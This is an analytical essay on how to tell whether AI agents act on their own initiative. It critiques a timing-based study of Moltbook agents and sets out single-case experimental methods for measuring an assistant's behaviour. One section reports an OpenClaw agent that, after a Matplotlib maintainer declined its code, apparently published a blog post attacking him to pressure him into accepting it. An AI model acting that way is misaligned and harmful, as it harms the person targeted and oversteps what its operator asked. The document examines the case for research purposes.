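Li looked for human influence mainly in the timestamps of posts. Moltbook's instructions had agents check the forum every four hours or more, so an agent left to its timer should post at fairly even intervals. An owner's requests to post come at irregular times. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every four hours with one that posts every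 twelve.

Here are two invented agents that each post five times in 16 hours:

| Agent | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

Agent B's gaps differ from the mean by −3, −3, −3 and 9 hours. The squares of these differences add up to 108. Dividing by three, one less than the number of gaps, gives 36, so the standard deviation is the square root of 36, or 6 hours. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1 as a sign of human influence, and calls anything in between mixed. By these thresholds, agent A is classed as autonomous and agent B as human-influenced.

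The extended version of the study covers 14 days and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had the five posts needed for a label. Li labelled 15.3% of those 9,838 autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% mixed.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six viral phenomena. The agents that started the consciousness claims, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the mixed group. The first agents to mention a secret language and to use the phrase "my human" had too few posts to classify. None of the six phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people had probably staged the most famous episodes through their agents.

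That result is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the originators, and those four look much like any four agents on the forum. Few agents are labeled autonomous. Among four classified agents picked at random, there is a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none would be autonomous and a 39% chance that at least three would be human-influenced.

The search for origins also relied on keywords, which for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It isn't obvious that this post started anything. Li regards its sophistication as a sign that a human wrote it carefully, but a language model can write such a post in seconds.

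### Why a timer can look like a person

At each heartbeat, an agent can choose whether to post. Suppose a timer wakes an agent every four hours, and the agent posts each time with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Its coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √(1 − *p*).

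An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71, so Li would call it mixed even though no person ever prompts it. To get below 0.5, it must post at more than 75% of its heartbeats. The agents classed as autonomous are therefore mostly those that post almost every time they wake. An agent that reads the forum and posts only when it has something to add would look less autonomous, even though its choice of when to post is a better candidate for initiative.

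Discretion of this simple kind cannot push the CoV above 1, but other ordinary events can. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that Moltbook shortened the heartbeat in its instructions from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's observation period. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, for two days at the old interval and one day at the new one, would have 12 gaps of four hours and 48 gaps of half an hour, which gives a CoV of about 1.2. Under Li's thresholds, this agent would be classified as human-influenced because Moltbook had changed the interval.

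OpenClaw also runs on the owner's machine, so closing a laptop at night stops the timer. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents in its data all spread their activity unevenly over the day, and several concentrated it within two to six hours. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found peaks during North American and European business hours and treated them as evidence that people often triggered the posts. This is reasonable, but people's computers are also more likely to be on during those hours.

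Later studies mostly support one half of Li's inference and dispute the other. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts regular timing as strong evidence of automation but argues that irregular timing has several other causes and so does not prove human authorship. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, although those agents otherwise looked automated. If they are right, Li's 54.8% includes many agents that nobody was prompting, and it is not a safe estimate of how much of Moltbook people were steering.

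A post can get a quick first comment without a person's involvement or an agent that watches the forum closely. Brach and colleagues report that half of the posts with comments got their first one within about 34 seconds. Their data contain 16,419 agents that commented. If only a tenth of these were active at a given time, with four-hour timers spread evenly, one of them would wake about every nine seconds.

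Timing is much better evidence of coordination. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, or 32% of all comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. Where several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median time between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together, and Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script. The comments were automated but followed a person's plan, a combination that doesn't fit on a scale from autonomous to human-influenced.

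### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so had to check the labels another way. The first version of the paper, dated 7 February, relied partly on agreement between timing and other signals, such as promotional language and owners with no followers on X. That agreement almost vanished in the extended data, where Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 both between timing and content and between timing and type of owner. Li now says that these signals capture different aspects of behaviour. The lack of agreement removes one reason for believing the timing method but doesn't refute it, because promotional language is a doubtful sign of human prompting when an owner can write it into a personality file.

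The main remaining check is the shutdown. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and cancelled every agent's login before returning. Li treats this as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researcher's control that affects some subjects differently from others. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were behind the irregular agents, because those agents came back first.

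Some of Li's numbers are inconsistent. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. The 36.9% also conflicts with the 54.8% of agents that Li labels human-influenced elsewhere. It matches the first version, which covered ten days and required only three posts, and in which 2,877 of 7,807 agents had a CoV above 1. If the 87.7% comes from the same older labels, the comparison is consistent, but it tests a classification that Li has since replaced. If the 87.7% comes from the newer labels, it should be compared with 54.8%, which reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

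A larger problem is that the shutdown itself makes agents look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would have eighteen gaps of four hours and one of 68. Its CoV would be 2.0, but without the long gap it would be zero. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second, but not the gap that the shutdown left.

An agent that resumed posting in the first six hours has the gap left by the shutdown in its record, while an agent that registered later does not. Early returners would therefore tend to have a higher coefficient of variation (CoV) than the rest even if people had prompted none of the posts. Li reports a probability below 10⁻¹¹⁷ that a difference this large would arise by chance, but this does not rule out a systematic error in the measurement. Calculating each agent's CoV only from its posts before the shutdown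 would remove the problem.

Even with the timing corrected, the shutdown would be a poor test. A person had to reconnect each agent, so how soon it returned depended on how soon its owner noticed the outage and acted. Owners who check on their agents often may also prompt them often, which would make early return a rough sign of frequent prompting, but nobody has measured how closely the two are correlated.

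Li also uses the shutdown as evidence in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.14% afterwards, which Li explains by saying that such posts depended on people, who had to rebuild their access. But Li also holds that the agents people controlled returned first. If both a quick return and a disappearance count as signs of human control, almost any pattern after the restart would have confirmed the theory.

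### Who started the run and who chose the words

Even perfect knowledge of the timers would show only what triggered each run. When a timer triggers a post, nobody prompted it at that moment, but its content may follow a file that a person wrote weeks earlier. *When Agents Talk* describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, though it acknowledges that some owners give them more latitude than others.

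*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) shows what such a file can contain. The researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook with a 20-minute timer. The rules for one group, called Maverick, included the line "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent." Maverick agents were also told to start conversations with other agents, so one that started a discussion was following an instruction, even though it would look entirely self-directed to an outsider who had only the timestamps. Its choice of topic may still be initiative, since the rules leave that to the agent.

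Moltbook also supplied instructions through a checklist, which agents fetched from its server at each heartbeat and followed step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the forum's instruction files and identified six changes over 40 days. New limits on posting changed behaviour immediately, but advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. These changes are better evidence about the effect of instructions than the shutdown is about the effect of human prompting, because the researchers know what changed and when. But the changes reached all agents together, so there was no control group to rule out the effects of other events on the same days.

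The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, had a similar source. Li points out that Moltbook's instructions suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Readers unaware of this could easily take the phrase for an affectionate custom that agents had invented. An agent that follows the suggestion is acting on an instruction, regardless of when it posts.

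Initiative can also be mistaken for reaction. If an owner types "go and post on Moltbook" and the agent founds a religion, the owner triggered the run, but founding a religion was the agent's initiative unless its personality file calls for it. Li claims that agents did not decide to discuss consciousness, because a person had prompted one to do so. This goes beyond the evidence, because irregular gaps between posts don't show whether the owner dictated the post or only told the agent to write something.

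*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between each agent's public self-description and its posts. Only 5.8% of real posts passed a threshold that 5% of random pairings would pass. An agent whose posts don't match its description may still be doing what its owner wants, because the public description is separate from the private personality file. For example, an owner may describe an agent as a philosopher and then set it to promote a coin.

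Coin promotion was common enough to affect statistics about the forum. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 posts on 9 February alone that were commands to create or trade tokens in a scheme called mbc-20. Li's extended corpus contains 226,938 posts in total, so it must have missed most of those commands or ended before that day. A count of posts made without a human prompt would include huge numbers of these commands, so a study's estimate of how agents behave could depend on whether it covers that day.

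### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A single case can be easier to investigate than a forum because there is one owner to ask. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Willison judged that the account was running on OpenClaw.

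In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that an agent of unknown ownership had autonomously written and published an attack on him to shame him into accepting its code. He considered it the first case of its kind outside a laboratory. The attack plainly harmed him, but "autonomously" was an inference at that stage, because the agent's owner was unknown and outsiders could not rule out that the owner had asked for the post.

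The operator came forward anonymously mid-month. According to Shambaugh's later post *The Operator Came Forward*, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, the operator said they had set up the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither commissioned the attack nor read it before publication.

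If this is true, the agent was following instructions when it offered code to Matplotlib, because its operator had set it up to contribute to such projects. The attack was the agent's own initiative, since nobody had requested it and a general instruction to contribute code doesn't call for a personal attack when a maintainer declines. The log of public events shows that the attack came after the rejection, but the order could have been the same if an angry owner had typed one sentence telling the agent to attack.

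The operator's statement is the only direct evidence on that point, and it comes from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying that they ordered the attack. How much of the attack was initiative also depends on the wording of the standing instructions. If they told the agent to blog about its work, then publishing a post was an instructed act, and only the choice of target and tone was initiative. If they told it to answer critics publicly, even less of the attack was its own choice. A copy of the personality file would help only if it were the version the model received that day, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own files.

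*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an agent produced an action, including its inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and tool calls. For the attack on Shambaugh, a record with these details would show what activated the agent after the rejection and whether the operator had sent it a message between the rejection and the attack. Because the operator had switched between models from several providers to prevent any one of them from seeing everything the agent was doing, a complete record could exist only on the operator's side.

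The operator's responsibility for the attack does not depend on whether the agent acted on its own initiative. They gave the agent its accounts and say they let it publish without reading what it wrote. Shambaugh notes that they also kept it running for six days after the attack appeared and did not explain why. They may not have looked at what it was doing, or they may have looked and let it continue. Approving the attack afterward would increase their share of the blame, but it would not mean they had requested it.

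## Recording a reactive baseline before a change

After the agent attacked him, Shambaugh could only try to reconstruct what had happened. A developer who is about to give her own assistant a memory can start keeping records before the change. Researchers in psychology and special education have long had to do the same with a single pupil or patient, and most of their advice applies to assistants.

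### One assistant as its own control

In a single-case experiment, a researcher measures one subject repeatedly under fixed conditions, changes something, and keeps measuring. Each stretch of measurements under the same conditions is called a *phase*, and each measurement is a *data point*. The subject serves as its own control because the researcher compares its behaviour before and after the change (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010, *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation*).

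The researcher forecasts that the baseline pattern will continue if nothing changes, and an effect is a departure from that forecast. *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* describes an account by Cooper and colleagues, who call the forecasting step *prediction*. They add *verification*, which means checking that the forecast holds where nobody has made the change, and *replication*, which means producing the effect again.

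Suppose the developer runs the same 40 prompts every day for six days, each in a fresh conversation, and each prompt gives the assistant one opportunity to take initiative. The assistant takes initiative 3, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 2 times. That is 16 of 240 opportunities, or 6.7%, so she would expect two or three cases on a later day. At that rate, chance alone would produce six or more cases on about one day in twenty, so one such day after she turns memory on would mean little. Five days with 9, 11, 8, 10 and 10 cases would clearly depart from the baseline.

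A description written from memory after the change cannot serve as a baseline, because even an honest user's recollection can be shaped by the result. A user whose assistant has just startled her with an unprompted question may remember it as having only ever answered, partly because the conversations that come to mind are the ones that contrast with the new one. She may also classify the same behavior differently. If the assistant asked "Would you like me to draft the email?" last month, she may have taken it for politeness then but see it as initiative now.

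Saved transcripts are much better than memory because their wording doesn't change. But Kratochwill and colleagues count studies of existing archives among the most problematic, because the researcher has little way to find out what else happened at the time. An old chat log usually includes what the assistant wrote, but not the model version or its standing instructions. A researcher can sometimes recover enough of the circumstances to argue that the change is the most likely cause of a difference in behavior, but it is easier to record them as they happen.

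### What the published standards require

Version 5.0 of the What Works Clearinghouse's handbook (2022) sets standards for single-case experiments. The Clearinghouse is a US Department of Education programme that rates research on teaching. Its *Study Review Protocol* (2025) supplements version 5.0, which is still in force.

In a single-case experiment, the researcher must measure the outcome repeatedly and decide when each phase begins. An outside researcher who measures before and after a company's update therefore isn't running one, however careful the measurements, because the company chose the date. A developer who controls the date can also draw it at random from a set of possible days, which stops her from choosing a convenient moment. Levin and Kratochwill (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, argue that randomisation can turn an observational study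 into a scientifically credible experiment.

The design must also allow at least three demonstrations of the effect at different points in time. One baseline followed by one change allows only one demonstration. If the initiative rate jumps when the developer turns memory on, the cause may be something else that happened that day. If an unrelated event has a one-in-ten chance of coinciding with any given change, and the coincidences are independent, it would coincide with all three changes only once in a thousand times. The developer can get more demonstrations by removing the change and restoring it, or by introducing it to several accounts on different dates. The minimum of three is a convention, and Kratochwill and colleagues concede that it has no formal basis.

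In 2010, the top rating required five data points in every phase. For designs that compare separate phases, version 5.0 requires six in the first baseline and five in each later phase. A phase with at least three data points also qualifies if all its values are identical. Other studies with three or four points in a phase can meet the standards only "with reservations".

Researchers must publish the measurement from every session, because an average can hide a trend. Kratochwill and colleagues give the example of a pupil who leaves her seat 20 times on the first day, 19 on the second, and so on, down to 11 on the tenth. If a teacher starts a useless treatment after the fifth day, all the later counts will still be lower than the earlier ones. The counts for an assistant whose memory fills up week by week could rise just as steadily before anyone changes anything.

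To catch such drifts, reviewers compare the last three points of the first baseline with all the earlier ones. They essentially calculate the share of pairs in which the later value is closer to the expected effect, counting ties as half. A study with a share above 0.85 cannot receive the top rating. The developer's six days contain nine such pairs. Since she expects memory to increase initiative, she counts the pairs in which the later value is higher and gets 2.5 out of 9, or 0.28, well below the limit.

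The clearinghouse calls 0.85 a relatively arbitrary threshold, intended to catch only egregious cases. With six points, some baselines with no trend still exceed it. If a baseline has no trend and its six values all differ, every set of three values is equally likely to come last. Two of the 20 possible sets give a share above 0.85, so one in ten such baselines would fail by chance.

### The objection to a fixed minimum

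Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019), in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, attacked the five-point rule from an earlier version of the handbook. In the paper, a position statement of the research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, a special education organisation, they argue that the number of measurements should depend on how much the measurements vary. For example, a pupil who cannot add fractions will score close to zero every time, and her school records may show this before the study begins. For decades, researchers had started with three measurements and added more if the results were unstable.

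Extra tests can also do harm. Harris and colleagues object to making a child fail repeatedly at something she can't do, and to leaving a child who injures himself without help while observers complete a baseline. Extra tests can also distort the result, because a pupil who becomes bored or discouraged does worse as the baseline goes on, and the teaching that follows then looks more effective than it was. Some journal editors had said they would reject otherwise sound studies that broke the rule.

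Version 5.0 partly answers this objection by accepting a baseline of three identical points, but it also raises the minimum for other first baselines from five to six. I think Harris and colleagues are right about pupils. No particular number of points guarantees a stable baseline, and the clearinghouse says the new figure comes from agreement among a small group of experts.

Most of their reasons are much weaker for an assistant. Another forty runs cost little, and a model that starts from the same text each time doesn't get bored. There are two exceptions. If the assistant saves notes on the test conversations, the developer should restore the same copy of its memory before every session. If it can cancel real hotel bookings, running the baseline could harm someone, so she should connect the assistant to a simulated booking site. Prior evidence is also less useful here than in a school,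 because a pupil's records come from tests, whereas people who believe that an assistant "only answers questions" usually haven't counted how often it does anything else.

The exception for identical values can mislead if each data point is a single conversation. Three conversations without initiative have identical values, but they rule out only initiative rates above 63%. Three sessions of 40 independent opportunities each, all without initiative, would rule out rates above about 2.5%.

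For an assistant, the number of opportunities therefore matters more than the number of data points. The developer should still spread the 240 runs over several days. If she did them all in one afternoon, she would get an equally precise rate for that afternoon but wouldn't know how much the rate varies from day to day when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

### What the record must hold

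The record has to describe the conditions as well as the behaviour, so that the developer or a sceptical reader can check whether each condition was the same before and after the change. Recording a condition does not by itself rule out a rival explanation.

| Item | What to save | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated identifier, not only the product's name | The company replaced the model in the same week |
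| Standing instructions | The full text of the system prompt, custom instructions and personality files | Somebody added a line such as "be proactive" |
| Memory contents | A copy of everything stored at the start of each session | Notes from earlier conversations suggested the act |
| Tools | Each tool, its description and its permissions | The assistant gained the means to do something new |
| Timers | Every timer or event that can start a run, and the text it passes to the model | The model ran more often |
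| Sampling settings | The temperature and any similar settings, and the number of runs per prompt | More randomness made unusual replies more common |
| Prompts | Every user message, in order | The user asked for more, or hinted at more |
| Transcripts | Every run, including uneventful ones, with tool calls and triggers | Somebody picked out the striking cases |
| Coding rules | The written criteria, with examples of borderline acts | The meaning of "initiative" shifted between phases |
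| Planned analysis | The main measure, the comparison, and the number of sessions in each phase | Somebody chose whichever measure had changed |

The developer needs only one copy of the conditions that cannot change by themselves. For example, she can usually fix the temperature once. But memory grows with use, and OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, so she needs a fresh copy of the memory and personality files for each session.

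Ordinary users can't fill in the whole table. A chat app may show a model's name without its exact version, and it usually doesn't show the company's system prompt. A user can still note the date and the displayed name, export her conversations and copy her saved memories. If she also runs the same prompts in a second account without the change, a hidden update that reaches both accounts should affect both sets of results.

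The planned analysis is the item people are most likely to leave out, because it doesn't describe the assistant. Suppose the developer looks at ten measures, such as remarks, offers, tool calls and messages per day. If the change had no effect, the measures were independent, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She could then report the measure that moved and sincerely believe it was the one she had cared about. *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Design* argues for choosing and justifying the measure in advance.

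The plan should set the length of the baseline in advance for a similar reason. Kratochwill and colleagues warn of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the developer decides to add memory after an unusually quiet day, the assistant will probably be more forthcoming the next day whether or not she adds it. Repeated measurements make this regression easier to spot, and a preset date prevents her from timing the change to follow a quiet day.

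### The same opportunities in both phases

A complete record can still support a false conclusion if the assistant had more chances to act in one phase than in the other. The clearest case is a timer that runs the assistant in only one phase. Without the timer, the assistant runs only when a user writes to it, so it cannot message first. Its count of unprompted messages is zero, but its initiative rate for starting conversations is undefined because it had no opportunities to start one.

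Suppose a developer adds a heartbeat that wakes the assistant every half hour, and the model sends a message on 5% of those occasions. With 48 heartbeats a day, it sends about 17 messages a week. It sent none before the change because it had no occasion to, so its tendency to write may not have changed.

The What Works Clearinghouse lists changes that affect "opportunities to respond" among its examples of confounding factors, which are differences between phases that could explain the result instead of the intervention. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* makes the related recommendation that the baseline should ideally contain every element of the later phase except the active ingredient. Its example is an internet programme that Dallery and colleagues tested to help people stop smoking. During the baseline, participants monitored their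 own smoking, took breath tests in front of a webcam and received money. In the treatment phase, they received the money only if the test showed that they had not smoked.

A developer who wants to test memory in an always-on agent should run the heartbeat during the baseline too, at the same interval and with the same text. The text matters because some heartbeats pass the model only the time, while others include an instruction such as "Report anything the user should know." The tools and permissions should also match, so that memory is the only difference.

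If the change is the timer, the developer can add a silent timer to the baseline. The program wakes the model at the same intervals and saves any message the model writes without delivering it. If the model writes messages at 5% of the silent wake-ups and 5% of the real ones, its inclination to write has not changed, and the timer has only given it occasions to write. The comparison works best for the first message, before a reply from the user can change the conversation.

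Without a silent timer, the developer can make claims only about the whole system. She can say that the product now contacts its users about 17 times a week and didn't before. That may be all a user cares about, but it doesn't show that the *model* has become more proactive. Pu and colleagues found a similar difference between model and system when students rated an assistant as less like a tool after only its triggers and display had changed.

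An assistant cannot ask how a job interview went if it has no record of the interview. If it starts asking after gaining a memory, it may have become more inclined to raise personal subjects, or it may just have more of them to raise. To tell which is true, the developer can put the fact into the baseline conversation, for example by having the user mention the interview a few messages earlier. If the assistant follows up equally often before and after the change, memory probably did little beyond supplying the information. If it follows up more often when the fact comes from memory, something about the memory system makes follow-ups more likely, perhaps a line in the model's instructions for using its notes.

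Users can also change the number of opportunities. A user who enjoys an unprompted question may write longer messages and reveal more about her life, which gives the assistant more information to use. Dividing by the number of opportunities corrects for an increase in that number, but not for the opportunities becoming easier. Using the same prompts in both phases avoids this problem, as does using fixed histories like those in ProactBench. However, a fixed script cannot show how a real user and her assistant would affect each other over several weeks.

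### Checking the labels

An initiative rate depends on somebody's decision about what counts as initiative. To check those decisions, two coders label the same acts separately, using the written coding rules. Suppose they label 100 acts as either initiative or reactive:

| | Coder B: initiative | Coder B: reactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: initiative** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Coder A: reactive** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
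| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 acts. That sounds excellent, but most of the acts are obviously reactive, and two coders who rarely use the other label will agree often whatever they think. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each coder labels 15% of the acts "initiative" and the rest "reactive". If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "initiative" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the acts and on "reactive" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61, which means the coders achieved 61% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

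The What Works Clearinghouse accepts agreement between coders of at least 80%, or a kappa of at least 0.60. The coders' agreement is well above the percentage threshold but only just meets the one for kappa. With 100 acts, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.84, so kappa could easily fall below 0.60 in a second sample.

When initiative is rare, percent agreement can be almost worthless. Suppose coder B doesn't read the transcripts and marks every act as reactive. She would still agree with coder A on 85 of the 100 acts and pass the 80% threshold, but kappa would be zero. A study of an assistant should therefore always report kappa, preferably with the full table.

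The table also shows how much the rate depends on the disputed acts. Both coders saw initiative in 10 of the 100 acts and at least one saw it in 20, so the rate is 10% if both must agree and 20% if one is enough. A reported rise from 12% to 17% would be smaller than this gap, which comes from disagreement about what counts as initiative. The coders should discuss the disputed acts, clarify the rules and practise on spare transcripts before they label those used in the study.

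Under the clearinghouse's rules, a second assessor must cover at least 20% of the data points, including some from every phase. The thresholds for agreement apply to the whole study, not to each phase. For an assistant, calculating agreement by phase as well is useful because coders may agree almost perfectly on a baseline in which little happens, then disagree about the new kinds of act that appear afterwards. That disagreement would not show in the overall figure.

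### Why coders should not know the phase

Two coders can agree and both be wrong. If both know that the developer has added memory and expect it to make the assistant take more initiative, they will tend to see more initiative after the change. Kratochwill and colleagues call this observational bias. They distinguish it from observer drift, in which observers gradually change their definitions as they work through the material, whether or not they expect a change.

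Suppose each phase contains 100 acts, of which 10 are clearly initiative, 10 are borderline and 80 are clearly reactive. Coders who expect a change treat the borderline acts as reactive in the baseline and as initiative afterwards. The measured share of initiative doubles, from 10% to 20%, although the assistant behaved the same way in both phases. Kappa doesn't reveal this bias, and could even be 1, because coders with the same expectation classify the borderline acts the same way.

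The remedy is to hide the phase from the coders. After both phases are complete, someone who isn't one of the coders removes dates and version names, mixes the transcripts and hands them over in random order. Mixing also deals with drift, because if the coders apply a definition more loosely as they work, this affects both phases about equally. If the developer had to label the baseline early to check that it was stable, the coders should label it again as part of the mixture.

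Some transcripts will reveal which phase they come from. A remark such as "You told me last week that you had an interview" shows that the assistant has a memory, and the researcher can't delete it without deleting the act being coded. She can at least measure the problem by asking the coders to guess the phase of each transcript. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they are usually right, she should report this and check whether the result still holds when she counts only the acts on which the rules leave no room for judgement.

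A model that does the coding needs the same precautions as a human coder. It can identify the phase from a date or version name, and updating it between phases amounts to observer drift. The researcher should save the model's exact version and prompt, and have it label both phases in one batch.

Blinding is hardest when the change is to the standing instructions. A coder has to read the instructions to tell an instructed act from initiative, but reading them reveals the phase. Dividing the work between two pairs of coders solves most of this problem. The first pair sees only the conversations and decides whether the user requested each act. The second pair sees both versions of the instructions and a bare list of the unrequested acts, mixed across phases, and decides whether each version called for each act. The researcher then looks up which version was in force when each act occurred and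 assigns the final label.

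## Testing whether behaviour has changed

With a careful baseline and blinded coders, a developer can establish that her assistant's initiative rate rose after she turned memory on, but whether she can attribute the rise to memory depends on what she compares the later rate with.

### Four designs and what they rule out

The simplest design measures the assistant for a while, makes the change and measures again. Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010), in *Conservative Dual-Criterion Method for Single-Case Research*, call this an AB design, where A is the baseline phase and B is the phase after the change. With enough opportunities, it can rule out chance, but not other events at about the same time, such as a new model or a user starting to write longer messages. It also provides fewer than the three demonstrations that the published standards require.

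An ABAB design removes the change and then reintroduces it. Suppose the initiative rate rises when the developer turns memory on, falls when she turns it off, and rises again when she turns it back on. A one-off event can't explain this pattern, but an event that comes and goes on the same dates could. If she turns memory on every Monday and off every Friday evening, she may be measuring the difference between working days and weekends. Choosing the dates at random makes it unlikely that another event will follow the same schedule.

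A reversal works only if the assistant returns to its earlier state once the change is removed, and stored memory can prevent that. Suppose the developer tests the instruction "be proactive" on an assistant that already has a memory. With the instruction in place, the assistant warns its user about a train, she thanks it, and it saves a note that she likes such warnings. When the developer deletes the instruction, the note remains and the assistant keeps giving warnings. The developer may conclude that the instruction had no effect, although it led to the first warning and therefore to the note.

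If memory itself is the change, turning it off is easy, but turning it on again raises a different problem. The first B phase began with an empty memory, so if the second begins with every note from the first, the two phases test different things. In both cases the developer can save a copy of the memory before the experiment and restore it at the start of each phase. But the developer cannot undo what the user has learned. Users who know that the assistant follows up on what they tell it may keep telling it more.

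A staggered (or multiple-baseline) design never turns memory off again, so leftover notes are not a problem. The developer records baselines on several accounts at once, then turns memory on at a different date for each. If memory is responsible, each account's rate should stay level until its own date and rise after it. If a company update raised the rate on every account on the same day, she would see the rise even on accounts where memory was still off.

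Timing is weak evidence when there are few accounts. Suppose the developer assigns accounts to dates at random, and the rises fit the actual assignment better than any other. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four accounts to four dates, so if memory had no effect, the actual assignment would still fit best one time in 24, or about 4%. With three accounts there are only six ways, so it would fit best one time in six. The accounts also have to be separate, because if two colleagues' assistants read the same shared notes, turning memory on for one may change the other.

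The last design compares the changed assistant with an unchanged copy over the same weeks. This is possible because an assistant's state consists of files: its instructions, saved notes, tool descriptions and settings. The developer can duplicate them all, turn memory on in one copy only, and give both copies the same prompts. A psychologist can't copy a pupil, and even twins have different histories, so experiments on people compare groups large enough for individual differences to even out.

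A parallel copy is especially useful because most assistants run on a model hosted by a company, which may change it without telling anyone. If an update makes the model more forthcoming, the rate rises in both copies, and the developer can see that memory didn't cause that part of the rise. In a before-and-after comparison, she would have attributed the whole rise to memory. In a reversal, an update halfway through could keep the rate high after she turned memory off, and she couldn't distinguish this from the effect of a leftover note.

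The copy doesn't help if the company updates only one account, as it may when it releases a new version gradually. She can detect this from her log of model versions only if the company reveals them. An update may also change how well the model uses its notes, so that the rate rises more in the copy with memory. The extra rise is real, but memory and the new model cause it together.

| Design | Rival explanations it rules out | Rival explanations that remain |
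|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Chance, given enough opportunities | Anything else that happened at about the same time |
| Removal and reintroduction | A single coinciding event | Notes left over from an earlier phase; events that repeat in step with the phases |
| Staggered introduction | An event that reaches all accounts on one date | Influence between accounts; an update that reaches accounts one by one |
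| Unchanged copy | Anything that affects both copies equally, including an unannounced update | An update to one copy only; an update that alters how the change works |

Two identical copies give different replies because the program draws tokens at random. The developer can run two unchanged copies alongside the changed one to see how much the unchanged copies' replies differ by chance alone.

### From 20 points to 8

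Suppose the developer codes 60 conversations from before she turns memory on and 60 from after, and counts those in which the assistant takes any initiative. The count rises from 6 to 18, so the rate rises by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%. This increase alone doesn't establish that memory tripled the assistant's initiative.

Her first task is to work out how much of the gain could be luck. The *standard error* measures how much a result would typically vary if she repeated the whole study. For the difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent conversations, it is

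√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*) = √(0.10 × 0.90/60 + 0.30 × 0.70/60) = √0.005 ≈ 0.071

or 7.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which is about 14 points here. The interval therefore runs from about 6 to 34 points. Since it excludes zero, luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole gain, though the gain could be much smaller than 20 points.

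This calculation treats the 120 conversations as independent. Suppose the 60 conversations in each phase came from six accounts, ten from each. One user may chat about her week, which gives the assistant plenty to follow up on, while another only asks for spreadsheet formulas. Conversations from the same account will then resemble one another. The *within-account correlation* measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for conversations that always come out alike. If it is 0.3 and the average rate of initiative is 10%, then when one conversation contains initiative, another from the same account has a 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 37% chance of containing it too.

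Ten similar conversations hold less information than ten unrelated ones. For groups of *m* conversations with a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor known as the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

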